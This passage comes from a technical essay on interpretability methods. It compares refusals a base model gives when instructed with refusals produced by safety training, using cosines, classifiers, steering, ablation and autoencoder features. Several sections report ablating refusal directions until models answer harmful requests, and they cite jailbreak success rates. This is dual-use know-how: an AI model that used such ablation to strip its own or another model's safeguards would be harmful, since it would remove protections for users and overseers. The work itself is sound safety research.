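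The result will also depend on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways on closely matched data. One method used example replies, another added written reasoning before each reply, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In every model, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain examples and from ORPO were the closest pair, and in Gemma their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. In those layers, a prompted vector with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to either one would be about as close to it as the two trained vectors are to each other.

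Many researchers will have no safety-trained copy of the base model and will use the developer's chat version instead. Developers teach chat models a format, a style and many skills along with refusal, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* points out that they often do not disclose how. If the chat model's activations differ from those of the prompted base model, any part of that training could be the cause.

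Activations from unrelated models can't be compared directly, because the 700th entry of one model's activations has nothing to do with the 700th entry of another's. Even models built by the same recipe need a rotation to align their activations if they were pre-trained separately. For models with different architectures, researchers can fit a linear map from one activation space to the other, but the map introduces a bias. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), refusal directions from two architectures had a cosine of 0.01 before mapping. After mapping, even random directions reached cosines of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction.

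A researcher could avoid all these mismatches by prompting a model that is already safety-trained, as Wang and colleagues do, so that the same weights produce both kinds of refusal. But matching activations would show only that the instruction activates what safety training put there, and a compliant model might have nothing similar to activate. Differing activations would also be hard to generalise from, because safety training may have separated the two kinds of refusal. Uncensored models are an intermediate case, since some of their original safety training may survive.

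### What a cosine similarity can hide

The researcher should compare contrasts, meaning refusal activations minus those for matched controls, because raw activations resemble each other whatever the model is about to do. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis*, the average cosine between activations for knowledge and safety refusals in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.983, and the average between their matched controls was 0.988. With the controls subtracted, the highest cosine between the two refusal directions at any layer ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

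A cosine in that range shows that two vectors have a good deal in common, but not what they share. For example, suppose activations have just three perpendicular axes, for harm recognition, declining and instruction-following, and three contrasts come out as follows.

| Invented contrast | Harm recognition | Declining | Instruction-following | Cosine with trained contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model: harmful minus harmless requests | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
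| Refuse-everything instruction: with minus without | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Non-refusing model: harmful minus harmless requests | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

For the prompted contrast, the cosine is

$$\frac{3\cdot 0 + 4\cdot 4 + 0\cdot 3}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.64$$

The match is less close than it sounds. If the researcher ablates the prompted direction from the trained contrast, the remainder is $(3,\ 1.44,\ -1.92)$, which has 77% of the original length. In general, ablating a direction whose cosine with the trained contrast is $c$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the length, so even a cosine of 0.9 leaves 44%.

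The last row is more troubling because a model that recognises harm but never refuses still gives a contrast with a cosine of 0.60 to the trained contrast. This contrast shares harm recognition with the trained one, whereas the prompted contrast shares declining with it, and the two are at right angles to each other. A moderate cosine can therefore come from different shared parts, and a researcher who saw only 0.64 and 0.60 could not tell which was which.

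Subtracting the non-refusing contrast from the trained one leaves $(0, 4, 0)$, whose cosine with the prompted contrast is 0.80. The rest of the gap comes from instruction-following. She could estimate that part by telling the model to answer every request with a fixed sentence that is not a refusal, such as "Thank you for your message". If that instruction gives $(0, 0, 3)$, subtracting it from the prompted contrast also leaves $(0, 4, 0)$, so the two match exactly. Real activations don't have labelled axes, but she can do the same subtractions.

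The cosine often predicts behaviour, despite its ambiguity. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured the cosine between the model's refusal direction and vectors for traits such as sycophancy. They then steered the model with each vector and recorded how it changed the success of a jailbreak that makes the model open its reply with a set sentence. The cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in that effect in five of six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the vectors opposed the refusal direction, so the result shows that the cosine separates vectors that promote refusal from vectors that suppress it, but it is less clear that a vector with a cosine of 0.8 would have a larger effect than one with a cosine of 0.6.

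### Subspaces and classifiers

If refusal involves several directions, the researcher can extract $k$ of them from each side and compare the subspaces that they span. With $U$ and $V$ as matrices whose $k$ columns are perpendicular and of length one, a common measure of overlap is

$$O(U,V) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random 5-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by about 0.001 on average. How large $k$ should be depends on how many directions it takes to control the behaviour, which Wang and colleagues call its steering dimensionality.

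A high overlap supports the claim that both kinds of refusal use the same region of activation space, but they could still use it differently. The measure squares every cosine, so a vector and its opposite have an overlap of 1, although one might cause refusal and the other prevent it.

Some measures add no evidence beyond the cosine. One is the projection of each direction onto the direction halfway between them. For two vectors of length one with cosine $c$, this projection is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, so even two perpendicular vectors would score 0.71. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* reports projections of 0.92 to 0.95 for its two refusal directions and takes these as a sign that most of each is shared, but the figures follow from the cosines of 0.70 to 0.79.

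A classifier does provide new information. The researcher fits a linear classifier to the trained side,

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and applies it without refitting to the prompted side. Good accuracy supports the claim that whatever separates refusing from answering on one side also separates them on the other. She should then do the reverse, because transfer can be lopsided. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis*, classifiers fitted to safety refusals reached accuracies of 0.80 to 0.86 on knowledge refusals. Classifiers fitted to knowledge refusals reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals, where guessing would give 0.5. A cosine is the same in both directions and could not have revealed this.

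Transfer can fail simply because a system prompt shifts every activation, putting them all on one side of the classifier's threshold. The researcher can avoid this problem by using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, because it does not depend on $b$.

A classifier may also transfer because it has learned to detect harm rather than refusal, since on the trained side nearly all refused requests are harmful and nearly all answered ones are harmless. The four-cell design helps separate the two by including harmless requests that the model refuses on instruction and harmful ones that it is about to answer. With the invented numbers, a classifier with weights $(3, 4, 0)$ raises its score by 16 for these harmless requests and by 9 for these harmful ones, and depending on the threshold it might classify both as refusals.

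If a refusal classifier fails to transfer between two checkpoints, a researcher can test a classifier for something else, such as truthfulness, to see whether the failure is specific to refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) fitted classifiers for true and false statements to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the Instruct version. On statements about cities, the base model's classifier was 95.9% accurate, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own. The two were within four percentage points of each other on five other sets of statements. Activations can therefore remain comparable after post-training.

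### Adding and ablating the other side's vector

To test for the same causal effect, the researcher takes a vector from one side and uses it on the other. She adds the prompted vector while a model handles harmless requests, scaled to the length of the trained one so that neither has an advantage:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert r_{\text{trained}}\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{prompted}}\rVert}\; r_{\text{prompted}}$$

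She then ablates the prompted vector while the safety-trained model handles harmful requests, to see whether trained refusals depend on it. She can also ablate the trained vector from the original checkpoint while it is under instruction to refuse. For several directions at once, stored as the rows of a matrix $V$, Wang and colleagues use

$$x' = x - V^{\top}(VV^{\top})^{\dagger}\,V x$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, which allows for directions that are not perpendicular.

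The model's own vector provides the standard of comparison. If $R_0$ is the refusal rate with no intervention, $R_{\text{own}}$ the rate after using the model's own vector and $R_{\text{other}}$ the rate after using the borrowed one, then

$$E = \frac{R_0 - R_{\text{other}}}{R_0 - R_{\text{own}}}$$

is the share of the possible effect that the borrowed vector achieves.

Du and colleagues ran both tests on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example dialogues, and Meta's Instruct model. A researcher would use the same design for prompted vectors, though none of the vectors in this study came from an instruction to refuse. The table shows the percentage of replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase, for 100 requests of each type.

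| Model under test | Source of the vector | Harmless requests refused after addition | Harmful requests refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples | No intervention | 1 | 99 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | Its own | 100 | 79 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | Base model | 85 | 99 |
| Instruct | No intervention | 0 | 98 |
| Instruct | Its own | 100 | 1 |
| Instruct | Model fine-tuned on examples | 98 | 36 |
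| Instruct | Base model | 8 | 95 |

In the model fine-tuned on examples, adding the base model's vector achieved 85% of the possible effect, while ablating it had no effect. But ablation could have only a small effect in that model, since ablating even the model's own vector lowered refusals by only 20 points. The Instruct model is a better test, because ablating its own vector lowered refusals by 97 points. Ablating the vector from the model fine-tuned on examples lowered them by 62 points, and ablating the base model's vector lowered them by 3.

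Ablation results need careful interpretation whether or not refusal survives. If it survives, the model may have another mechanism for refusing, even if it normally uses the ablated one. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering one attention head in Gemma had little effect, and they suspect that the other heads compensated.

Ablating the prompted vector may also stop refusals even if the vector contains no declining. In the invented example, removing the harm-recognition axis from the trained contrast leaves all 4 units of declining. But researchers usually ablate at every layer, and if declining depends on harm recognition, removing harm recognition at every layer will prevent declining from arising. The researcher should therefore also ablate the harmfulness direction for comparison. If this stops refusals just as well, the prompted vector may have stopped them because it contains some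 harm recognition.

### Why steering success does not show a shared mechanism

Steering a model with a vector gives only limited evidence that the vector represents a concept, because a great many vectors can have the same effect on the output. Researchers nonetheless often treat steering as a way to confirm that they have found the right representation. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) list this among the advantages of representation engineering in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers. They argue that if adding a vector has the expected effect, researchers can be more confident that it represents the concept. This is reasonable up to a point, since a vector with no effect would be a poor candidate.

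*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why. For small changes, adding a vector $v$ to an activation changes the output by about $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each entry of the activation. Many directions $n$ have almost no influence on the output, so that $Jn \approx 0$, and then

$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn \approx Jv$$

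Adding any amount of $n$ to a vector changes its direction but not its effect. A prompted vector could therefore match a trained one in every steering test and still differ from it in all the directions that don't affect the output.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, show how this works inside a model. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they obtained refusal vectors in three ways: by difference in means, by training a vector to predict suitable replies, and by training one to favour suitable replies over unsuitable ones. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that carries the steering effect. They measured how faithful a circuit $C$ is with

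$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the steered reply's next token to the unsteered one. $M$ is the whole model under steering, and $\varnothing$ is the model without it. In Gemma, about 900 of 8,790 connections were enough for a faithfulness of 0.85.

The circuits for the three vectors were largely the same, with overlaps of about 90% or more. Each vector also worked well through the circuits found for the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. A low cosine between two vectors therefore doesn't show that they work differently, since they can still act through the same components. But steering also reveals little about where an activation came from. Cheng and colleagues could study only the connections from the steering layer onwards, because earlier layers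 are identical with and without steering. The test therefore leaves out whatever normally produces refusal activations in those earlier layers.

Steering can also work by pushing activations into a state the model would never reach on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies vectors that make a model carry out a task and are much larger than the model's natural activation changes. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four other vectors of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09, so direction clearly mattered. But part of the effect was tied to a particular word. When the researchers swapped the labels that the model should answer with, the unsteered model followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse. A refusal vector might similarly promote the words "I can't" without reproducing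 the decision to decline.

To compare the mechanisms, the researcher has to identify which components write the activation. One way is to measure how much each attention head and MLP adds along the trained direction during trained refusals, do the same for prompted refusals, and compare the rankings. She should first check that each ranking is stable. Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts 1,000 times and measured how well the rankings of causally important components agreed. In Gemma, the correlation was 0.93 after training with written reasoning, but only 0.45 after training on plain examples and 0.39 after ORPO. When resampling the prompts alone gives a correlation as low as 0.39, a poor match between trained and prompted refusals is little evidence that their mechanisms differ.

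### Comparing sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can indicate what two vectors share. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features,

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j(x)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. Researchers can interpret many features by reading the texts on which they are strongest. For each side, the researcher computes how much the average strength of every feature changes between answering and refusing, lists the features that change most, and measures how far the lists $A$ and $B$ agree:

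$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score alone has the same weakness as a cosine. If the three invented axes were features, the trained list would contain harm recognition and declining, and the prompted list would contain declining and instruction-following, so the score would be 1/3. The non-refusing model's list would contain only harm recognition, yet it would score higher, at 1/2. The method's advantage is that she can read the lists and see which features they share.

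Joad and colleagues found 11 refusal directions that had nearly the same effect when added. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they attribute this to a core of features shared by all the refusal categories, along with others specific to each. A test might find that prompted and trained refusal are related in the same way, with a shared core for declining and separate features for the reason.

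The comparison is fair only if the features mean the same thing in both checkpoints. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on base models could reconstruct the activations of chat models, which is encouraging. But an autoencoder trained on the original checkpoint may have no feature for something that safety training created. The reconstruction error would then absorb that part of the activation, and the two kinds of refusal would look more alike than they are. The researcher should check whether the error is larger for trained refusals than for prompted ones.

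### Baselines and controls

A cosine means little until the researcher knows what unrelated vectors would score. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

or 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions. This is an easy standard to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so vectors computed from real activations tend to resemble one another more than random ones do.

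Shuffled labels give a stricter baseline. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "refused" and "answered", recomputes the vector and repeats the comparison many times. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that refuse questions an image cannot answer, shuffles the labels within each category of question. This keeps the number of refusals in each category the same, so the shuffled vector reflects the same mix of topics as the real one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* uses a shuffled-label baseline for classifiers, and finds that a classifier for refusal in general exceeds it by about 0.45 in AUC, while a classifier for the type of refusal exceeds it by only about 0.11.

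A shared baseline can create similarity out of nothing. Suppose the researcher computes the trained contrast as $A - C$ and the prompted contrast as $B - C$, using the same harmless activations $C$ for both. If the three averages differed only by independent noise of equal size, the expected cosine would be

$$\cos(A - C,\ B - C) \approx \frac{\lVert C\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert C\rVert \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\lVert C\rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

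where $C$ now stands for the noise in that average. This applies whenever both contrasts come from one model, as they do when the prompted model is already safety-trained. Using different harmless requests for each contrast removes the problem.

Noise can also hide a real match. To find out how much, she splits the prompts on each side into random halves, computes a vector from each half and takes the cosine between the two. If the halves agree at $\rho_t$ on the trained side and $\rho_p$ on the prompted side, then a prompted-trained cosine $c$, also computed from halves, understates the true one, which is about

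$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\rho_t\,\rho_p}}$$

For example, if the two estimates have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, they would have a cosine of only about 0.73 even if the underlying directions were identical. Prompted refusals from a weak model may well be this noisy.

The wording of the refusals should also match. Otherwise, the vectors may differ only because one model is about to write "I'm sorry" and the other "I cannot". The researcher can compare only refusals that begin with the same words, then repeat the comparison with a different opening to check the result.

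Generation is not perfectly repeatable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts went from refusal to compliance. Differences of a few percentage points, such as the 3-point drop in the Instruct model's refusal rate with the base model's vector, could come from this variation.

After ablation, she must also check that the model still writes sense. A model that produces gibberish uses no refusal phrases, so a keyword count would record a success. Wang and colleagues guard against this with the score

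$$S_{\text{ablation}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - M_i)\,Q_i$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if reply $i$ is a refusal and $Q_i$ is 1 if it is coherent. Only a coherent answer counts. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ablating three or five directions from harmful-request refusals began to damage the replies, and the score fell. A low score can mean either persistent refusal or broken text, so the rate of incoherent replies needs reporting alongside it.

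Steering by addition needs the same check. Nguyen and colleagues steered a Llama-3.1-8B model they had fine-tuned on plain examples and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Its accuracy fell from 35.5% without steering to 16.5% at a strength of 5 and to zero at 10. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so at the higher strength the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed under the same treatment, so each model has to be tested separately to find the strength at which steering stops being informative.

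## What models contain before safety training, and what training changes

An instruction changes a model's input but not its weights, so it can only trigger mechanisms that the weights already contain. Safety training can also add new ones. Prompted activations can therefore match trained ones only if the mechanisms that trained refusal uses existed before safety training.

### The chat model's direction in base models

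In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or takes over something the base model already has. They ran 128 harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base versions, and recorded the activations at a newline added to the end of each instruction. They measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the refusal direction from the chat model. In the base models, as in the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the base model already has this representation and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

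This is better evidence about harm than about refusal. In the crude model used earlier, the chat model's direction is roughly $h + f$, the shift for harmful content plus the shift for refusing. Suppose a base model recognises harm but never refuses. Between harmless and harmful instructions, its average activation moves by $h$, and the movement along the chat model's direction is

$$\hat{r}^{\top}h = \frac{\lVert h\rVert^2 + h\cdot f}{\lVert h + f\rVert}$$

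This is positive unless $h$ and $f$ strongly oppose each other, so the base model would show the pattern in the appendix even with no trace of $f$. The choice of token also favours $h$, because the newline comes at the end of the instruction, before any label that introduces a reply, and Zhao and colleagues measured the model's response to harm at about the same point. Arditi and colleagues didn't add or ablate anything in the base models, so the appendix can't show whether the direction would make a base model refuse.

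### Base models that refuse

An experiment posted online in September 2024 found that some base models often refuse harmful requests, which contradicts the same appendix's statement that base models do not. The researchers compared three base models with their chat versions: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, and counted the replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%.

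The researchers did not instruct the base models to refuse, but the prompt format may have encouraged refusal. Qwen's base model responded adequately to the ordinary chat template. Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so the researchers changed the label before the reply from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they removed Vicuna's usual system prompt so that the base model would not pick up refusal from the prompt's description of an assistant. One reader of the experiment suggested that a base model would expect a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant". If so, the label alone acts partly as a role prompt. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact refusal rates, since small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

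They then used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to extract a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model. Adding either direction to the base models made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. Ablating the refusal direction in the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated refusals. The researchers took these results as evidence that chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that pre-training had already built.

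The ablation result is the more informative of the two because it shows that these base models' ordinary refusals depend on some component along the direction. This component could still be $h$, since ablating a harm component can stop refusals by itself. The base model and the chat model therefore need not share a representation of declining.

LLaMA 1 behaved differently. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Adding a direction from either model still caused refusals, but with the base model's own direction, the model often claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to carry it out, which the researchers called "incompetent refusal". Ablation did not work on the LLaMA 1 base model. In Vicuna, ablating its own direction stopped refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. For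 this pair, chat training seems to have done more than strengthen an existing mechanism.

### The dispute over pre-training data

Readers objected that Qwen and Gemma may not be base models in the usual sense. The technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, says that earlier Qwen models were used to filter the pre-training data and write some of it, and that instruction data was mixed in. These readers suspected that Qwen 1.5 was trained in a similar way. Google's report on Gemma 2 says that the pre-training data was filtered to reduce unwanted or unsafe text.

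Synthetic text and instruction data could teach refusal directly if they contain refusals, and filtering could teach it indirectly by removing examples of compliance. Suppose a body of text contains 100 exchanges that begin with a harmful request, of which 90 end in compliance and 10 in refusal. A model that learns these frequencies will refuse 10% of the time. If a filter removes 80 of the 90 harmful answers but none of the refusals, a model that learns the new frequencies will refuse half the time. The developer's choice of text has then produced some of the effect of safety training, even though the model was trained only to predict text.

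LLaMA 1 is the main evidence against this explanation. All of its web text dates from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the researchers thought its other sources were unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style replies. It still refused about half of the requests. Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, a public dataset from 2020, refused 13% in the informal test described earlier. The reader who proposed the filtering explanation withdrew it because of LLaMA 1. The researchers' best guess was that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how to" are common on the internet, which would also explain why LLaMA 1's refusals so often cited a lack of ability.

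Ordinary web text seems to be enough for some refusals. But the refusals that resemble a chat model's, and that respond to the same direction, came from the two models whose data may already have included or favoured such refusals. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so three pairs aren't enough to separate the effect of the data from the effect of ability. If a researcher prompts a recent base model and finds a close match with trained refusal, the match may be real but still depend on assistant-like text in the pre-training data, so an older base model might not give the same result.

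### Base-model directions in chat models

Du and colleagues tested transfer the other way, from base models into chat models, and reached a more negative conclusion. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, whose results appeared earlier, and two of the pairs from the September 2024 experiment, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the percentage of replies that began with a stock refusal phrase.

| Chat model under test | Source of the vector | Harmless requests refused after addition | Harmful requests refused after ablation |
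|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | No intervention | 3 | 85 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Its own | 68 | 4 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 27 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | No intervention | 2 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | Its own | 75 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | Base model | 9 | 87 |

In Qwen, adding the base model's refusal vector to the chat model had 37% of the effect of adding the chat model's own vector, and ablating the base vector had 89% of the effect of ablating the chat vector. In Gemma, the figures were 10% for addition and 11% for ablation. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that directions from base models have limited effect on chat models.

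That fits Gemma well, but it understates the Qwen ablation, which nearly succeeded. Qwen's trained refusals mostly depend on something the base model's vector captures, even though adding that vector only weakly induces refusal. A vector that mainly represents harm would behave this way, because ablating it could stop refusals, while adding it to a question about cooking might not cause one. The results on harmful requests also fit, since adding the base vector raised Qwen's refusals from 85% to 100%, as much as Qwen's own vector did.

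The prompts were also less closely matched for Gemma than for Qwen. Qwen's base model was prompted with the same kind of chat markers as its chat version. Gemma's base model was prompted with "assistant" where the chat version normally has "model", and both vectors came from the last token of the prompt, right after that label. Some of Gemma's poor transfer could therefore come from the template. Qwen's developers are also suspected of including instruction data in pre-training, which could help explain the difference because Qwen's base model would then have been closer to a chat model from the start.

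### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The September 2024 experiment suggests that base and chat models share a refusal mechanism, while Du and colleagues report that post-training changes it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all of the 2024 interventions were in base models, whereas Du and colleagues tested transfer in chat models.

Adding a vector to a model changes its behavior only if some part of the model responds to that vector. The chat model's vector is roughly $h + f$. A base model that refuses some harmful requests already responds to $h$, so adding the chat model's vector can make it refuse more, even if $f$ has no effect. The chat model's refusals may depend on connections that training added or strengthened, and the base model's vector may not act on those. The chat model's vector can therefore work in the base model even when the base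 model's vector fails in the chat model.

Ablating the LLaMA 1 base vector from Vicuna, a chat model, failed to stop refusals. Du and colleagues later obtained the same result for Gemma and for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

A researcher who only wants a prompted vector that makes a compliant model refuse can test it in that model, and the 2024 results are encouraging. To claim that the vector captures what safety training produces, she needs to show that it controls refusal in the safety-trained model. Her vector, like Du and colleagues' base vectors, comes from weights without safety training, so their results are the closer precedent and a reason for caution. The comparison is not exact, because their base vectors came from contrasting harmful with harmless requests, and an instruction to refuse might activate parts of the base model that this contrast misses.

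In the Llama-3.1-8B base model, ablating the direction found by the contrast lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. Adding the direction made the model refuse 59% of harmless requests. The direction could therefore cause refusal, but it did not control the few refusals that the base model already made. Ablating the same direction failed to stop refusals in the Instruct model, possibly because it never represented refusal well, even in the base model.

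Du and colleagues also report a very low cosine similarity between this base vector and the vectors from the two trained versions. Under the crude model, training leaves $h$ alone and adds $f$, so the base and trained vectors would share $h$ and have at least a moderate cosine similarity. Either training also changed $h$, or the measurement lowered the similarity. The measurement could have lowered it because the selected vectors came from different tokens: the fourth from the end of the prompt in the base model, the second from the end in the model fine-tuned on examples, and the last in the Instruct model.

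In this family, adding the base vector succeeded only in the model fine-tuned on examples, which then refused harmless requests even more often than the base model did. Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on examples left the model generally prone to refuse, and that the preference training in the Instruct model may have reduced this tendency. The explanation is plausible but hard to test with these models. One developer fine-tuned the first model on a public dataset and Meta fine-tuned the Instruct model on its own data, so preference training is only one of the differences between them.

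Their truthfulness classifiers and steering both transferred well between these base and chat models. When they added a truthfulness direction to Llama-3.1-8B Instruct to change its verdicts on statements about cities, the base model's direction achieved 0.90 of the possible effect, compared with 0.88 for the Instruct model's own direction. A general mismatch between base and chat activations is therefore unlikely to explain why refusal directions transfer poorly.

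### Features that drift during fine-tuning

Training could change the refusal direction by creating new features or by changing when existing ones activate. Prompting could reproduce the resulting activations only in the second case. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue for the second in *Feature Drift*. They trained sparse autoencoders, with 65,536 features each, on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then used them to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. Moving from base to chat activations raised the unexplained share of the variance by only 2 to 3%, on top of about 5% from moving to chat text.

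An obvious explanation is that base and chat activations are nearly the same, so that an autoencoder for one must work for the other. To test this, they ran both versions of each model on identical text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. This was 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens they computed

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

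averaged over tokens, where $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The features active in the two models also differed, with only 10 to 50% of all the active features being active in both. The chat models seem to combine features from the same stock differently, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift.

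They then examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction $r$ in the usual way and looked for the autoencoder features that were most active on harmful instructions relative to harmless ones, separately in the chat model and the base model. From the top $k$ features in each list, they built the closest approximation to $r$ that they could:

$$\min_{c_j \ge 0}\ \Big\lVert r - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, d_j \Big\rVert^2$$

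Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $c_j$ is its weight. With 64 features, the approximation from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with $r$, compared with 0.34 for the base model's list.

The two approximations differed more when used to intervene on the chat model. Ablating the one built from the chat model's list lowered the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as ablating $r$ itself, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. Ablating the one built from the base model's list left about 70% of replies safe, and adding it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests. The two lists shared 5 of their 64 features. Two random lists of this length would share almost none, so chance does not explain the overlap, but the features that respond most to harmful instructions are mostly different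 in the two models.

This complicates the crude model, which treats $h$ as the same before and after training. If harmful requests activate largely different features after training, subtracting the base model's contrast from the chat model's will not isolate refusal. Such a difference could also help explain why Gemma's base vector transferred so poorly in Du and colleagues' tests, though they used the larger 9B model. But part of the difference may come from the prompt format. Galichin and colleagues recorded the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a newline after the bare instruction, with nothing to indicate that an assistant would reply.

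Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give further evidence that features learned from base models can describe trained refusal. They used autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to study the chat versions, and found separate sets of features for harm and for refusal. In the chat models, recognising harm helps to activate refusal. Intervening on the harm features suppressed the refusal features at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, against 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. It also lowered the probability of "I", which usually begins these models' refusals, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama.

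Training could still add something new. An autoencoder with far more features than the activation has entries can approximate many vectors, including some that the base model never uses. The approximation with a cosine of 0.51 also leaves about 74% of the squared length of $r$ unexplained, and that remainder could include something new. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found features specific to fine-tuned models, including features for apologising.

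The feature lists suggest a direct test of prompting. A researcher could instruct the base model to refuse, or give it the role of an assistant, and check whether the 64 features from the chat model's list become active. If they do, prompting can activate the features that training made responsive to harm. If the model refuses while those features remain inactive, it is refusing in some other way. Galichin and colleagues' comparison didn't test this, because they gave the base model neither an instruction to refuse nor an assistant's role.

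### Different training methods produce different refusals

Even a researcher who knew everything about the base model would still have to choose which trained refusal to compare with the prompted one. Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of training a base model, which gave different refusal directions, as described earlier, and models that behaved differently. The table shows the percentage of attacks from StrongREJECT, a collection of jailbreak prompts, that succeeded, and the percentage of prompts from XSTest, which are harmless but worded to look harmful, that the models refused.

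| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeeded | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless prompts refused | Gemma-2-9B: attacks that succeeded | Gemma-2-9B: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 | 6.0 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Example replies | 34.3 | 59.6 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Replies with reasoning | 6.7 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

After training with written reasoning, Gemma answered harmless prompts almost as often as the base model did, while the other two methods made it refuse about a third of them. A base model prompted to refuse harmful requests will also have a particular balance between missed attacks and mistaken refusals, so it may behave much like one of these trained models and very differently from another.

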